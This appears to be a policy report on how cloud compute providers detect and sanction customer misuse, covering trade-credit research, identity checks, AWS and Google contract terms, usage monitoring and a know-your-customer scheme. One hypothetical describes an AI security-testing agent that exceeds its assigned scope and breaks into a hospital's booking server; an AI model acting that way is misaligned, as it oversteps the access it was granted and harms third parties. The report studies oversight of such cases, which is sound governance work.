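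This steadiness may not carry over to a provider with a very large customer. When workers were scarce, a firm in the rehiring markets earned an average of 13 points per trade, and no single worker could ruin it. By contrast, the provider in the earlier model had a strong reason to tolerate a breach because finding another customer for the capacity could take a year.

Real firms seem to take account of how easily a customer could leave. McMillan and Woodruff (1999), in *Interfirm Relationships and Informal Credit in Vietnam*, surveyed 259 private and collectively owned manufacturers in Hanoi and Ho Chi Minh City between 1995 and 1997, as the country moved away from central planning. 91% of managers said that no court could enforce a contract with a customer. When a manufacturer delivered goods before payment, the customer's main reason to pay was therefore to keep its supplier.

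McMillan and Woodruff measured this trust by the share of the bill the customer paid after delivery. It averaged 38% across 224 relationships, but in almost half of them it was zero. The share was 13 percentage points lower if the manufacturer's most important competitor was within a kilometre. Each additional maker of similar goods nearby lowered it by a little under one point, though that estimate is less certain. For some relationships, the manufacturers also estimated how long the customer would need to find another supplier. Customers who would need more than a week were more likely to get credit, though the statistical confidence in this result is also only moderate.

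The effect of a nearby competitor was 19 points among manufacturers with up to 50 employees. Among larger manufacturers, it was small enough to be due to chance, and the number of similar firms nearby mattered more. The sample is also skewed towards success, because the manufacturers all belonged to a chamber of commerce and the survey asked about their oldest surviving customer as well as their newest. Credit shows what suppliers expected of their customers, which is not quite the same as what the customers did.

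With those reservations, the study supports the part of the model about the customer's loss. If a week's delay is enough to affect a supplier's trust, a provider should have considerable leverage over a lab that has written its software for that provider's chips and would need months to move. Losing a customer mattered to the manufacturers too, since the median customer in the survey bought 30% of its supplier's output. But in three-quarters of the relationships the supplier made the same product for others, so it could presumably have sold the goods elsewhere. A cloud provider has that option only if another customer can use the cluster.

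An unpaid bill is also much easier to notice than a phishing page on a rented server. Vietnamese suppliers gave credit because they expected customers to pay, and they would soon know if a customer didn't. The study provides no evidence about promises that can be broken without the other side ever finding out.

### New customers and old ones

The Vietnamese manufacturers gave more credit to customers they had known for longer. After two years, the share of the bill paid after delivery was about 14 percentage points higher than at the start. McMillan and Woodruff suggest that suppliers begin with small amounts to identify unreliable customers early, when they can't do much damage. The data cannot rule out that relationships lasted longer because the two sides trusted each other more from the beginning.

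Better evidence on the age of relationships comes from Kenya, where a political crisis suddenly made promises harder to keep. *The Value of Relationships* (Macchiavello and Morjaria, 2015) uses four years of customs records covering every shipment of roses out of the country and naming the seller and the foreign buyer. Kenyan growers can sell roses at the Dutch flower auctions, which check quality and guarantee payment, or directly to a foreign wholesaler, usually without a contract that a court could enforce. Roses spoil so quickly that if a buyer claims they arrived in bad condition and the seller denies it, nobody can prove who is right. Of 74 growers in a survey, 32 had a written contract with their main buyer, and fewer than a third of those contracts included any terms on the volume, quality or timing of deliveries.

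Auction prices can be used to calculate a minimum value for a relationship. Suppose, with invented figures, that a grower has promised a wholesaler 50,000 roses at 10 cents each, and the auction price rises to 14 cents. The grower could make an extra $2,000 by breaking its promise and selling at auction. If it delivers to the wholesaler anyway, its future business with the wholesaler must be worth at least $2,000 to it. The same reasoning applies to the wholesaler when the auction price falls below the agreed price.

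Macchiavello and Morjaria found that the value of a relationship limited the volume of trade, as the theory predicts, and that this value rose with the relationship's age. An order that is too large makes it profitable to cheat once and leave. A cloud provider could similarly cap what a new customer may rent and raise the cap as the customer builds up a record. This would restrain new customers, for whom termination is otherwise a weak threat.

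The crisis came after the disputed presidential election of December 2007, when ethnic violence broke out in some of the regions where growers worked. Of the 74 firms surveyed, 42 were in those regions. On average, half of these firms' workers were missing during the violence, compared with 1% elsewhere, and the firms replaced only about 5% of the missing workers. Ksoll, Macchiavello and Morjaria (2021), in *Electoral Violence and Supply Chain Disruptions in Kenya's Floriculture Industry*, attribute the fall in exports mainly to these absences. The growers could not serve all their buyers, so they had to choose which ones to supply.

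During the crisis, growers' deliveries were lowest in their newest and oldest relationships and highest in those of middling age. Macchiavello and Morjaria attribute this pattern to reputation. A new relationship is worth little, so a grower will not spend much to protect it. A somewhat older one is worth more, and the buyer is still judging whether the grower is reliable. In a very old relationship, the buyer already knows that the grower is reliable and will not change its mind because of one bad month. An earlier version of the paper adds that growers who delivered during the crisis were more likely to keep the buyer afterwards, as one would expect if buyers took note of who delivered.

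This suggests that the threat of lost business could be weak for a cloud provider's newest and oldest customers. A new customer has little to lose. A customer of ten years may reasonably expect forgiveness, so it may follow the rules less carefully than one that is still proving itself. The comparison with Kenya isn't exact, though. Everybody knew about the violence there, so a long-standing buyer had an innocent explanation for a missed delivery. A provider that finds a long-standing customer running a fraud has no such explanation, and might well decide that it had misjudged the customer all along.

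A provider short of chips must also decide which customers to disappoint, as the growers did. The evidence suggests that it would protect the relationships in which its reputation is still in doubt, which may not be the oldest or largest. Large cloud contracts differ because the customer can sue over missing capacity, so a provider may honour its promise even to a customer whose future business it doesn't value.

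The buyers also stood to lose if a relationship ended. In a summary by the American Economic Association, Morjaria says that buyers who have found a seller they trust don't want to search for an untested one. The industry returned to its previous sales volumes by the next season. A lab and its provider may be similarly reluctant to start again with a new partner. That would help preserve their relationship but also make it harder to end over a breach.

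### What suppliers tell each other

A supplier's threat is stronger if other suppliers hear about the offence. In Vietnam, manufacturers gave about 20 points more credit to customers they had first heard about from other businesses. The 12% of manufacturers who talked to a customer's other suppliers at least once a month gave 19 points more. McMillan and Woodruff asked whether these contacts helped by providing information or by making punishment possible. Information from others matters most before a supplier has its own experience with the customer, so its effect should fade. The effect of business networks persisted, which suggests that suppliers also used them to punish customers who did not pay.

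McMillan and Woodruff found no evidence that manufacturers gave more credit if they belonged to a trade association that reported on the reliability of trading partners or offered arbitration. Only 9% of manufacturers belonged to one, so the test was weak, but the result is a reason for caution about a common register of banned cloud customers. The gossip that worked in Vietnam came from people who sold to the same customer and would probably remember what it had done. A database entry might be less persuasive, although it could reach a provider on another continent.

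The survey also covered a practice close to a know-your-customer check. Before the first sale, 46% of manufacturers visited the customer's premises, and one manager said he was looking into "financial capability and personality". Customers who were visited received about eight points more credit, but the estimate is too imprecise to rule out chance. The business networks had a larger and clearer effect. If the same is true in the cloud, a provider may learn less from inspecting a new customer once than from the customer's history with other providers. Those competitors have little reason to share that history.

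Vietnamese suppliers did all this to make up for the absence of courts. Cloud providers can sue, at least when they can find the customer. Johnson, McMillan and Woodruff argue that relationships can sustain existing dealings, while workable courts help new ones begin. A cloud provider can therefore accept an unknown customer more readily than a Vietnamese manufacturer could, because its written terms give it some protection before there is any relationship to lose.

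### Posing as a customer

All these sanctions depend on knowing who the offender is. Researchers can test how well firms check this by posing as would-be customers under a false identity and recording what the firms ask. Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman did this by writing to firms around the world that set up shell companies. Shell companies have no real business of their own and can hide the person who controls them. Many of the firms that replied were willing to go ahead without proper proof of identity.

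The firms that replied willingly had not completed a sale, and some might have asked for documents later. But the result matters to cloud providers because a company set up by one of these firms can become their customer. A provider that accepts registration papers as proof of identity will miss whatever the firm that prepared them missed. According to Interconnected, blacklisted companies already rent chips through shell companies, which shows how this could happen. Only checking the beneficial owner would help, and that takes much more work than checking whether a company exists.

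A firm that sells shell companies for a one-off fee has little reason to check its customers' identities. A provider renting out a large cluster has more reason, because it expects to deal with the customer for years. For self-service accounts, the provider's incentives are closer to those of the shell-company seller.

A test of companies that make synthetic DNA to order shows that checks can also fail when firms have volunteered to carry them out. Members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, a trade group that covers an estimated 80% of the world market, screen orders for dangerous sequences. The laboratory of MIT professor Kevin Esvelt ordered fragments of the 1918 influenza virus to see which companies would supply them. Genetic Literacy Project's *The Spanish flu killed 50 million people* (2024) reports that 36 of 38 companies sent some. Only one company noticed a hazard and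 asked for proof of biosafety approval.

Twelve of the 13 consortium members shipped the order, as did 24 of the 25 non-members. With so few companies, that difference means nothing, so membership in a scheme that promised screening did not predict whether a company would stop this order. A count of cloud providers that have a know-your-customer policy could be just as misleading.

The checks failed partly because each company judged its own order and had no way to know what the others were supplying. They were also voluntary, and the cost of having people review orders rises with the number of orders. In *It shouldn't be easy to buy synthetic DNA fragments*, Esvelt calls the material surprisingly easy to get, even from companies that check. He does not put all the blame on them, because governments have not required the whole industry to screen. In June 2026, scientists, security experts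 and former White House officials called for a law that would require this, according to GEN's *Open Letter* (2026).

It is harder to say what the test shows about customer checks, because the companies mostly screen the sequence and then check the customer if the sequence looks dangerous. Their methods for judging customers are less developed and rely on conversations between staff and the buyer. To find out how much the buyer's identity matters, researchers would have to send similar orders from different kinds of customer. EBRC's *End-to-End Stress Testing (E2EST) of DNA Synthesis Screening* set out a plan to do this in 2024 and 2025, with customers of "different attributes" and sequences of different levels of risk.

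Cloud providers are worse off than DNA companies in one way, because they can rent out a machine without learning what the customer runs on it, while a DNA company has to read a sequence to make it. Cloud providers therefore have to rely more on checking the customer. But a cloud provider that becomes suspicious in the second month can still stop the machines, whereas a DNA company cannot take back what it has shipped.

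A customer could spread small jobs, such as hosting scam websites, across a dozen clouds as easily as the researchers spread their DNA orders, but could not easily split up a very large training run. The DNA test is therefore a stronger warning about ordinary accounts than about the clusters that frontier labs rent.

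## What the contracts say

A provider's right to cut off a customer comes from the contract between them, which also sets how fast the provider may act and who bears the loss. AWS and Google Cloud publish standard terms for customers who have not negotiated their own. A lab that sells models through a cloud adds its own terms, as Anthropic does for Claude on Amazon Bedrock, the AWS service that offers ready-made AI models. Microsoft, Oracle and specialists such as CoreWeave write their own contracts, which may differ on any of these points.

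AWS's rules are spread over a customer agreement, an acceptable-use policy, service terms last updated in May 2026 (AWS, 2026), and a Responsible AI Policy last updated in January 2025 (AWS, 2025). Google's main contract changed in September 2026, according to *Google Cloud Terms* (2026), a record kept by ConductAtlas, a company that tracks such changes. Anthropic's terms for Bedrock, which appear in AWS's *Serverless Third-Party Models on Amazon Bedrock*, date from August 2025.

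| | AWS | Google Cloud | Anthropic, for Claude on Bedrock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks on other systems | Bans violating the security of any computer or network | Bans unauthorised access to Google's own services; general bans cover other targets | Separate usage policy |
| Weapons | AWS's AI services only: no lethal function without human authorisation or control | Google Maps Platform only: no unlawful use of weapons | Separate usage policy |
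| Surveillance | AWS's AI services only: no unlawful tracking or monitoring | No "invasive" purposes | Separate usage policy |
| Unlawful use | Banned | Banned | Banned |
| Grounds for immediate suspension | Security risk, possible liability, possible fraud, material breach, unpaid bills, insolvency | Late payment or, with delayed payment methods, a risk of non-payment | Risk to the service, breach of policy, legal bar, higher costs, loss of a supplier |
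| Time to fix a breach | Two business days for banned content, if not urgent; 30 days before termination | 24 hours for a policy violation; none if Google finds a material breach incurable | 30 days before termination |
| Investigation | May investigate and demand information | No such right in the acceptable-use policy | May ask customers to verify their identity and use |
| End users and resale | Customer answers for its users and must suspend offenders; no resale | Customer must not allow users to break the policy; resellers set their own terms | Customer answers for its account; resale needs approval |
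| Charges | AWS may bill for the period of suspension | Google may bill a full month after bad faith | No special rule for suspension |
| Liability | None for lost profits or downtime; otherwise up to 12 months' payments | Customer defends Google against suits over its data or applications | None for suspension; otherwise up to 12 months' fees |
| Appeal | No internal appeal; arbitration in the US and some other countries, courts elsewhere | Appeal to Google | 45 days of talks, then arbitration |

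Google's 24-hour rule and the customer's duty to defend Google are less certain than the other entries because both come from a ConductAtlas summary that a language model wrote and no person checked.

### Banned uses

AWS forbids customers to violate the security of any network, computer or device. The nearest equivalent in Google Cloud's acceptable-use policy protects only Google's own services and equipment. A customer who used Google's machines to attack someone else's server would break the general bans on illegal activity, on violating the legal rights of others and on distributing viruses. The outcome would usually be the same, but Google would have to make a legal judgment, while AWS would only have to make a technical one.

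For customers who only rent machines, neither provider's acceptable-use policy mentions weapons or surveillance. AWS's Responsible AI Policy does forbid unlawful tracking and lethal weapon functions without human control, but it applies only to the AI services AWS provides, including other companies' models. It doesn't cover a lab that trains its own model on rented machines. A company that lawfully trained a targeting system for an army this way would probably break neither provider's rules. If the provider objected, it would have to rely on a privately negotiated term or its right to end the contract without giving a reason.

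Providers can be more specific when they want to be. AWS bans cryptocurrency mining outright, whether or not it is legal.

When AWS decides whether a customer has broken its acceptable-use policy, it may consider the customer's ability and willingness to comply, including its procedures for finding and removing banned activity. A lab with a large abuse team can therefore expect more patience than a two-person company whose user did the same thing. This is sensible because the lab is more likely to fix the problem, but it also gives AWS a respectable reason to be lenient with a customer whose revenue it needs.

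### From notice to termination

AWS can suspend a customer immediately upon notice, and an email counts as notice once AWS sends it, even if the customer never receives it. AWS only has to reasonably determine that the customer's use poses a security risk, could be fraudulent or could expose somebody to legal liability; it doesn't have to prove a breach. This low threshold makes sense because AWS can reverse a suspension, though it also makes mistaken suspensions more likely.

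AWS normally notifies the customer of banned content and may disable it if the customer has not removed it within two business days. It can disable content without first notifying the customer if the content is illegal or threatens its services. AWS also closes the accounts of repeat infringers "in appropriate circumstances", which lets AWS decide how many chances a customer gets.

After a suspension, AWS may terminate the contract immediately if the problem cannot be fixed, or after 30 days if the customer has not fixed it. If AWS suspects fraud but cannot prove it, it can still end the contract for any reason with 30 days' notice. It would need to invent a breach only to remove the customer sooner or to escape a longer commitment.

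The reason for termination also affects whether the customer can retrieve its data. If AWS ends the contract without cause, it leaves the data in place for 30 days, and a customer who has paid its bills can retrieve it. AWS does not promise this when it terminates for a breach or at a government's request. A developer that kept its only copy of a trained model on AWS could therefore lose the model, which might be a far greater loss than the expense of moving to new machines. This would greatly increase *L*, the earlier model's term for the customer's loss from termination. The developer can avoid this risk by keeping a copy elsewhere, which makes the threat of termination weaker again.

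Google's terms have moved closer to AWS's. ConductAtlas reports that Google previously had to give customers 30 days to fix a material breach, but since September 2026 it can terminate at once if it reasonably decides that the breach can't be fixed. If Google thinks a customer who pays by bank transfer might not pay, it can also suspend that customer before any bill is late. A new category called "Customer Malfeasance" covers dishonesty, bad faith and attempts to avoid fees or usage limits. Google can respond by charging for a full month's use of all the customer's user accounts, including those disabled during the month.

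AWS has changed its suspension rules less. The change log in AWS's *Customer Agreement* (2026) lists 12 updates from January 2024 to June 2026, most about addresses, taxes and the Amazon subsidiary that signs the contract. It lists no change to the right to suspend. But AWS can revise its terms at any time by posting a new version, so it could ban a use and suspend customers for it the next day. Anthropic usually has to give its Bedrock customers 30 days' notice of a change.

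### Identity and investigation

AWS's contract relies largely on what customers say about their own identity. Customers must register with accurate information and declare that neither they, nor their banks, nor anyone who owns or controls either, is on a sanctions list. A fraudster can also make this declaration, so it does not replace a know-your-customer check. But if AWS later discovers that the declaration was false, it can prove a breach without knowing what the customer ran on its machines.

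AWS may investigate suspected violations and ask a customer for information about its content, including copies of the applications it gives its own users. Customers of AWS's AI services must also explain their intended uses on request. Anthropic can require a Bedrock customer to help verify its identity and its use of Claude. A customer that refuses breaks the contract, so the provider can act against it even if the suspected violation remains unproven.

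These rights to ask questions matter because AWS promises not to access customers' content except to maintain or provide its services, or to comply with the law or a binding government order. It is unclear how much searching for abuse counts as maintaining a service. AWS also promises not to use a customer's content or account-level usage data to compete with that customer, which should reassure AI labs that rent from AWS, since Amazon develops AI models too.

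### An AI agent attacks a server

Suppose a software company pays a cloud provider $100,000 a month and runs an AI agent to look for security flaws in its own website. The agent goes beyond that website and breaks into a hospital's booking server. At ten o'clock on Monday morning, the hospital complains to the provider.

If the provider is AWS, it holds the company responsible for everything that happens under its account, authorised or not, unless AWS's own breach caused it. The company therefore can't excuse itself by saying that nobody intended the attack. Because the agent poses a security risk to a third party, AWS may suspend the agent's machines or the company's whole account within minutes. If AWS is satisfied that the danger has passed, it could instead use the milder procedure for banned content, which would give the company until Wednesday morning.

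Whether AWS can terminate the contract immediately depends on whether the problem to be fixed is the agent, which the company can repair, or the break-in, which it cannot undo. AWS could probably defend either reading, so it could choose between ending the contract on Monday and waiting 30 days for a repair.

Google Cloud's acceptable-use policy explicitly covers AI agents. If ConductAtlas's summary is right, Google would ask the company to correct the violation and could suspend it 24 hours later, on Tuesday morning, if it had not. An automated attack can do most of its damage in that time, so Google can presumably suspend customers sooner in an emergency. It could also terminate the contract immediately if it judged that the breach could not be fixed. The new charges for malfeasance would probably not apply, because the company did not act in bad faith.

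The company bears most of the losses from a suspension. Suppose AWS suspends the company's whole account for ten days, and the company loses $2 million in sales. It cannot recover this from AWS, which accepts no liability for lost profits or unavailable service. AWS may also bill the company for those ten days, about $33,000 at its usual rate, even though the company could not use the machines.

The hospital might also sue AWS for $3 million. The company would have to cover that claim and pay for the time AWS's lawyers and other staff spent answering subpoenas about it. The contract's cap on damages doesn't apply to this duty. But a small company may not have $3 million, and AWS would have to pay whatever the company could not. AWS therefore has its own reason to stop the attack quickly. Google's terms likewise require the company to defend Google if the hospital sues over the company's application,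 according to ConductAtlas.

Suppose the complaint was false and the agent never touched the hospital's server. AWS may still have acted within its rights, because it needed only a reasonable belief. Even if the company proves the belief was unreasonable, it can't claim its lost sales, and AWS's liability for other losses is capped at 12 months of payments, or $1.2 million at most. In the EU, these limits do not protect AWS if it was grossly negligent or acted wilfully. An American customer would have to go to an arbitrator, who could order AWS to restore the service, though perhaps too late to save the business. For customers on AWS's standard terms, *D*, the damages a provider risks by cutting somebody off, is therefore close to zero. This makes the threat of suspension more credible, but gives AWS little financial reason to avoid mistakes.

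If the agent runs on Claude, bought through Bedrock, Anthropic could suspend the company's access. The company would have to defend Anthropic too if the hospital sued over a use that broke Anthropic's policies. Without the model, the agent could not decide what to do next, but any attack program it had already started on the rented machines would keep running until AWS or the company stopped it.

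### When a cloud sells a lab's model

Suppose a travel company builds a chatbot on Claude through Bedrock, and a visitor uses it to write phishing messages. The visitor has signed no agreement with AWS or Anthropic. Those companies apply their rules to the visitor through the travel company, which must comply with both sets of policies and is responsible for what its users do. A use that AWS permits can still violate Anthropic's usage policy or its rules on which countries it serves.

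Any of the three companies can cut the visitor off. The travel company must do so immediately once it learns of the violation. AWS may suspend him individually or suspend the travel company, and Anthropic may suspend the travel company's access to Claude. If AWS and Anthropic can't tell one visitor from another, they can stop him only by suspending the travel company. That gives the company a strong reason to police its users, even those worth almost nothing to it.

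The lab that develops a model writes its usage policy, but the cloud provider is better placed to notice violations. AWS may tell a model's developer how customers use the model, but not share their content. Cohere, a lab that sells through cloud providers, can access customers' data only when it provides support, though it receives figures such as the volume of use. Its terms therefore require customers to report violations by their users and to follow its instructions, which can include restricting a user's access.

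AWS does some of the enforcement for the labs. Its automated systems on Bedrock may look for violations of the labs' policies as well as its own. A 2024 copy of AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* warned that AWS might ask a customer whether it was complying with a lab's policy, and might suspend the customer's access to Bedrock if it was unwilling or unable to comply. A customer that broke one lab's rules could therefore lose access to every model on Bedrock.

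Anthropic, Cohere and AI21 Labs sell their own models on Bedrock, but AWS itself sells Alibaba's Qwen models there, under licences published with the models. Alibaba does not run the service either, so in practice only AWS can cut off a Qwen user on Bedrock. With Claude Platform on AWS, a separate product, Anthropic instead processes the customer's data outside AWS under its own terms, while AWS handles the billing. Anthropic can enforce its policy there without relying on AWS to see the traffic, although AWS can withdraw the product at any time.

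The contracts also cover what happens if the cloud provider and the lab stop working together. If a supplier cut Anthropic off from something it needed to serve its Bedrock customers, Anthropic could suspend those customers without owing them anything. Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms* also disclaim responsibility for the cloud platforms. AWS may terminate a customer's agreement immediately if AWS loses a partner whose technology it uses to provide the services. A cloud provider that stopped working with a lab would therefore lose its share of the lab's sales but would probably owe little to their shared customers. Those customers would bear most of the disruption despite having broken no rules.

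### Resellers

AWS's standard agreement forbids customers to resell its services, so authorised resellers need a different contract. One such contract, which appears in Law Insider's *AWS Services Interruption Sample Clauses*, lets AWS immediately suspend the reseller's accounts through which the customer uses AWS. AWS notifies only the reseller, which must then tell the customer. The customer keeps any claim it has against the reseller, even though AWS decided to suspend the accounts.

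Google leaves more of the enforcement to its resellers. According to Google Cloud's reseller guide, the reseller sets the customer's terms of use and can suspend the customer, for example over an unpaid bill. Google itself suspends customers only rarely, when it sees a possible violation of its own terms. Even then, the reseller must explain the suspension, and the customer has to work with the reseller to have it lifted.

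Some of these customers have never accepted Google's terms. In July 2026 Google Cloud (2026) clarified its rules for partners on how to address abuse by such customers. The reseller is also the company that knows, or ought to know, who the customer is. If the reseller doesn't check, or doesn't give Google the name, a customer that Google has banned could return through it without Google recognising them.

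### Private terms and unused powers

The public terms are a default, and individual customers' contracts may differ. AWS's service terms allow for customers who have some "other agreement" with the company, and ConductAtlas advises businesses to check whether their own contracts give them longer to fix a breach than Google's new terms do. Changes to the standard terms may also take effect later for existing customers. Google Cloud (2025) revised its terms in October of that year, but the new version applied to each existing customer only from their next renewal.

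The largest customers have the most to gain from negotiating. SpaceX and Anthropic have their own notice terms, and so does Israel in Nimbus, its government cloud contract with Google and Amazon. A lab that has promised a provider $100 billion probably has not agreed to let the provider end the contract for any reason on 30 days' notice. It may also have insisted on longer periods to fix a breach, higher damages for a wrongful suspension, or a rule that only senior executives can order one. Each of these would make the provider slower to act. The public terms are therefore poor evidence of what AWS can do to a frontier lab, though they are good evidence for self-service customers.

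A provider may not use the broad powers its contract gives it. Courts may read those powers narrowly, and the provider may ignore violations for years. Under AWS's agreement, failing to enforce a rule does not waive it, so a customer can't safely assume that AWS will keep tolerating a violation. The agreement also forbids customers from communicating publicly about the contract or their use of the services, so they may never learn how AWS has treated others. An AWS customer who complained publicly about a suspension, as an operator of wind and solar plants did about Google in 2018, could be committing a further breach.

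## What providers can learn about their customers

A provider can only punish a breach it notices. In the earlier model, the chance of detection, *q*, was one in five for every breach, but the real chance depends on what the customer is doing. A provider will almost certainly notice a customer using ten times as many chips as planned, because it bills for them, but it may never find out that a customer with an ordinary cluster is training a model for a forbidden purpose.

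In 2024, Heim and colleagues sorted providers' data into five kinds, using six interviews with providers and the privacy policies of AWS, Google Cloud, Microsoft and three specialist providers. They focused mainly on AI training, so the last column of the table extends their list to the rules in ordinary acceptable-use policies.

| Data | Can the customer falsify it? | Breaches it could help reveal |
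|---|---|---|
| Identity and payment | Much of it | False registration, sanctioned customers, banned customers who return |
| Billing records | Hardly or not at all | Hijacked accounts, unauthorised resale, undeclared large-scale training |
| Power and network use | Partly, probably with slower performance | Cryptocurrency mining, training declared as something else, some attacks on other systems |
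| Chip utilisation | Partly, probably with slower performance | Mining and undeclared training, with more precision |
| Code and data | The provider normally cannot see it | Phishing, malware, illegal content, the purpose of a model |

Some of their policy proposals are out of date because they built on a US executive order revoked in January 2025, but providers still collect the data. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, from April 2026, rates billing records and basic power monitoring as usable today. It places identity checks slightly further off, because providers would have to coordinate them.

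### Identity, payment and billing

A provider typically holds the customer's name, email address, phone number, tax number and card or bank details, and sometimes a copy of a government identity document. It also logs the IP address, time zone, device and language settings of the people who use the account. Customers can fake much of this, but faking all of it consistently is harder. Suppose a new account is registered to a design studio in Utrecht, but everyone logs in from another continent, using a device that a banned customer used last month. The studio may have an innocent explanation for the location, but it would struggle to explain why it shares a device with that customer.

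Identity data can help reveal customers who should not have an account at all, such as a company under sanctions or a fraudster returning under a new name, but it is of little use against a genuine company that misbehaves.

Billing records list the type and number of machines a customer used, and for how long. Heim and colleagues consider them very difficult or impossible for a customer to alter. A sudden jump in a small firm's bill can be the first sign that somebody has stolen its credentials to mine cryptocurrency. If a firm steadily uses far more computing than a firm its size could need, it may be reselling capacity. If a customer orders tens of thousands of AI chips on a fast network, the provider can tell before anything runs that large-scale training is likely. But a phishing site needs so little computing that it will not stand out on the bill.

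### Power, network and chip use

To keep a cluster running, providers measure the power it draws and the traffic between its machines. A very large training run has a recognisable pattern. Thousands of chips work at a fairly constant rate for weeks and exchange data with each other in regular ways, but they exchange little data with the internet. A cluster that answers questions from a chatbot's users constantly exchanges data with the outside world. Cryptocurrency miners also keep chips busy around the clock, but mining requires little communication between machines.

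Unusual traffic leaving a cluster might show that a customer is attacking somebody else's servers, although an attack that needs only a few messages would probably go unnoticed. Power data are less specific. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports that BLOOM, an openly available language model, used about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day during training, an average of 150 kilowatts. A climate simulation or a financial model could draw the same amount, and nobody has published a study of how often power monitoring would confuse these workloads with AI training.

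The provider may also be able to see how hard the chips in each machine are working and how fast data move in and out of their memory. Some providers already collect these figures, which allow finer distinctions than power use does. But Heim and colleagues warn that the figures could expose details of the customer's data.

Software can learn to recognise different kinds of work from such measurements. Classifiers trained on records of more than 3,000 jobs from MIT's Supercloud system reached 95% accuracy across ten types of AI model. Even that accuracy would produce many false alarms. Suppose a provider runs 1,000 large jobs a month, ten of which are undeclared training runs, and the software misclassifies about 5% of jobs of either kind. It will probably catch nine or ten of the training runs, but it will also flag about 50 innocent jobs. If the errors were independent, an honest customer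 that ran one large job a month would have a nearly even chance of being flagged within a year. A flag therefore gives the provider good reason to ask the customer about the job, but weak grounds for suspending the customer's account.

Real customers would also be harder to classify. Heim and colleagues point out that the researchers ran most of the jobs themselves, on few kinds of hardware and probably with more uniform software than real customers would use. Nobody has systematically tested the classifiers against customers who disguise their work, and accuracy falls when a customer spreads training over several providers.

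Heim and colleagues therefore suggest that providers both measure usage and question customers. The provider first lists which of its clusters could train a frontier model and records the usage patterns of known jobs on them. Anyone who wants such a cluster must prove their identity and declare what they will run. Software then compares the declaration with the measured pattern, and staff investigate doubtful cases. This makes a breach easier to prove, because a customer that declared a weather simulation but ran a training job has made a false statement, and the provider can act on that without knowing what the model is for.

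### Code and data

Providers would learn the most from a customer's code and data, but they normally promise not to look at them. A provider therefore can't distinguish a model that reads X-rays from one that selects military targets if both run on similar clusters. Some providers now also sell "confidential computing", in which the hardware hides a customer's work even from the provider.

The same hardware might eventually help providers check what customers do. A protected part of the chip would run the customer's code and produce a verifiable statement about one property of the code, for example that the customer ran a particular safety test or did not use a particular dataset. The provider would learn only that fact. When Heim and colleagues wrote in 2024, nobody had fully validated these techniques in commercial use.

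A cloud that sells access to finished models can learn more about what its customers are doing, because their requests pass through its own systems. *Position* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026) describes automated monitoring that would keep a request for inspection only if a highly accurate filter detected signs of a particular misuse, such as work on a dangerous pathogen. The provider would combine this with other evidence, so a suspicious request and a sudden jump in computing use might together justify opening selected logs, unless the customer was a verified laboratory with a legitimate reason for both.

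They doubt, however, that monitoring at the necessary scale would be legally and commercially viable. Most of them work at Google DeepMind, whose parent company sells cloud services, so they have some reason to know what customers would accept, but they also have a stake in the answer.

Without such monitoring, providers depend on outsiders to report many kinds of breach. The victims of phishing or a break-in can complain, as the hospital did in the earlier example. But a model that a customer has trained but not yet used has no victims, so the provider is unlikely to receive a complaint until it is too late to withhold the compute.

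### Counting operations

Providers can at least estimate how much computing a customer has done. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, published in September 2026, gives this formula:

compute = peak operations per second × utilisation × active seconds × number of accelerators

"Accelerators" are the AI chips. The peak rate is how fast one chip could run under ideal conditions, and utilisation is the share of that rate it achieves. The result is a total number of arithmetic operations.

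Suppose a customer uses 10,000 chips for 30 days, or 2,592,000 seconds. Each chip has a peak rate of 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second and achieves 40% of it. The total is

10<sup>15</sup> × 0.4 × 2,592,000 × 10,000 ≈ 1.04 × 10<sup>25</sup>

This is just over 10<sup>25</sup> operations, the amount of training compute above which the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk.

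If the provider cannot measure utilisation, it can multiply the chip-hours it has billed by an assumed rate. The customer in the example has paid for 7.2 million chip-hours. Their total is below the EU's threshold if the provider assumes 30% utilisation (7.8 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations), but above it if the provider assumes 50% (1.3 × 10<sup>25</sup>). A customer near a threshold could therefore dispute the provider's figure in good faith. The provider could also estimate utilisation from power use, but a chip's power use does not rise in proportion to the work it does.

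The provider can draw some conclusions without knowing utilisation. Even at 100% utilisation, these chips could have performed no more than 2.6 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations in 30 days, so the provider can rule out a training run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations on its machines in that month, even if the customer discloses nothing about its workload.

The total does not show whether the customer trained one large model, trained twenty small ones, or spent the month answering requests from the users of a model it had already trained. Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, add that developers run many trials before and during a project, so a project's total compute can be two to four times what the training used. If all the work in the example belonged to one project of this kind, the training would have taken between 2.6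 × 10<sup>24</sup> and 5.2 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations.

Heim and colleagues say providers should also record how fast a customer computes. A customer that trains a model in stages with several providers may keep its total computation at each one below a reporting threshold, but the rate may still match that of a much larger run.

The amount of compute a customer uses is also an imperfect guide to danger. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* acknowledges that some of the most worrying uses, including the development of weapons of mass destruction, may not need an exceptional amount of compute. Counting operations is much less useful for finding a small group with a harmful purpose than for finding frontier developers, most of whom are well-known companies with lawful purposes.

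### A know-your-customer scheme for large users

Egan and Heim proposed in October 2023 that the US government require compute providers to check their largest customers. At the time, American cloud companies had no duty to verify a customer's identity before giving it access to advanced AI chips.

1. The government sets a threshold in total operations and reviews it regularly. Egan and Heim suggested starting with the amount used to train models such as GPT-4, which cost an estimated $50 million to train.
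2. A customer approaching the threshold proves that it is a real company. It supplies its incorporation papers, registered address and tax number, and the names of its directors and senior managers.
3. It also identifies its beneficial owners, meaning anybody who exercises substantial control over it or owns at least 25% of it. The provider records their dates of birth, nationalities, home addresses and identity numbers.
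4. The provider checks these details against government registers. It asks what the compute is for and, where relevant, who will sublet it.
5. The provider watches for changes that don't fit the stated purpose, such as signs of training by a customer that said it would only run finished models.
6. It reports customers who match a "high-risk" profile to the government. A customer might match because it is on a sanctions list, because the source of its money is unclear or because it wants far more compute than today's leading models need.
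7. It keeps a record of the customers it accepted and refused, and cuts off any customer that the rules exclude.

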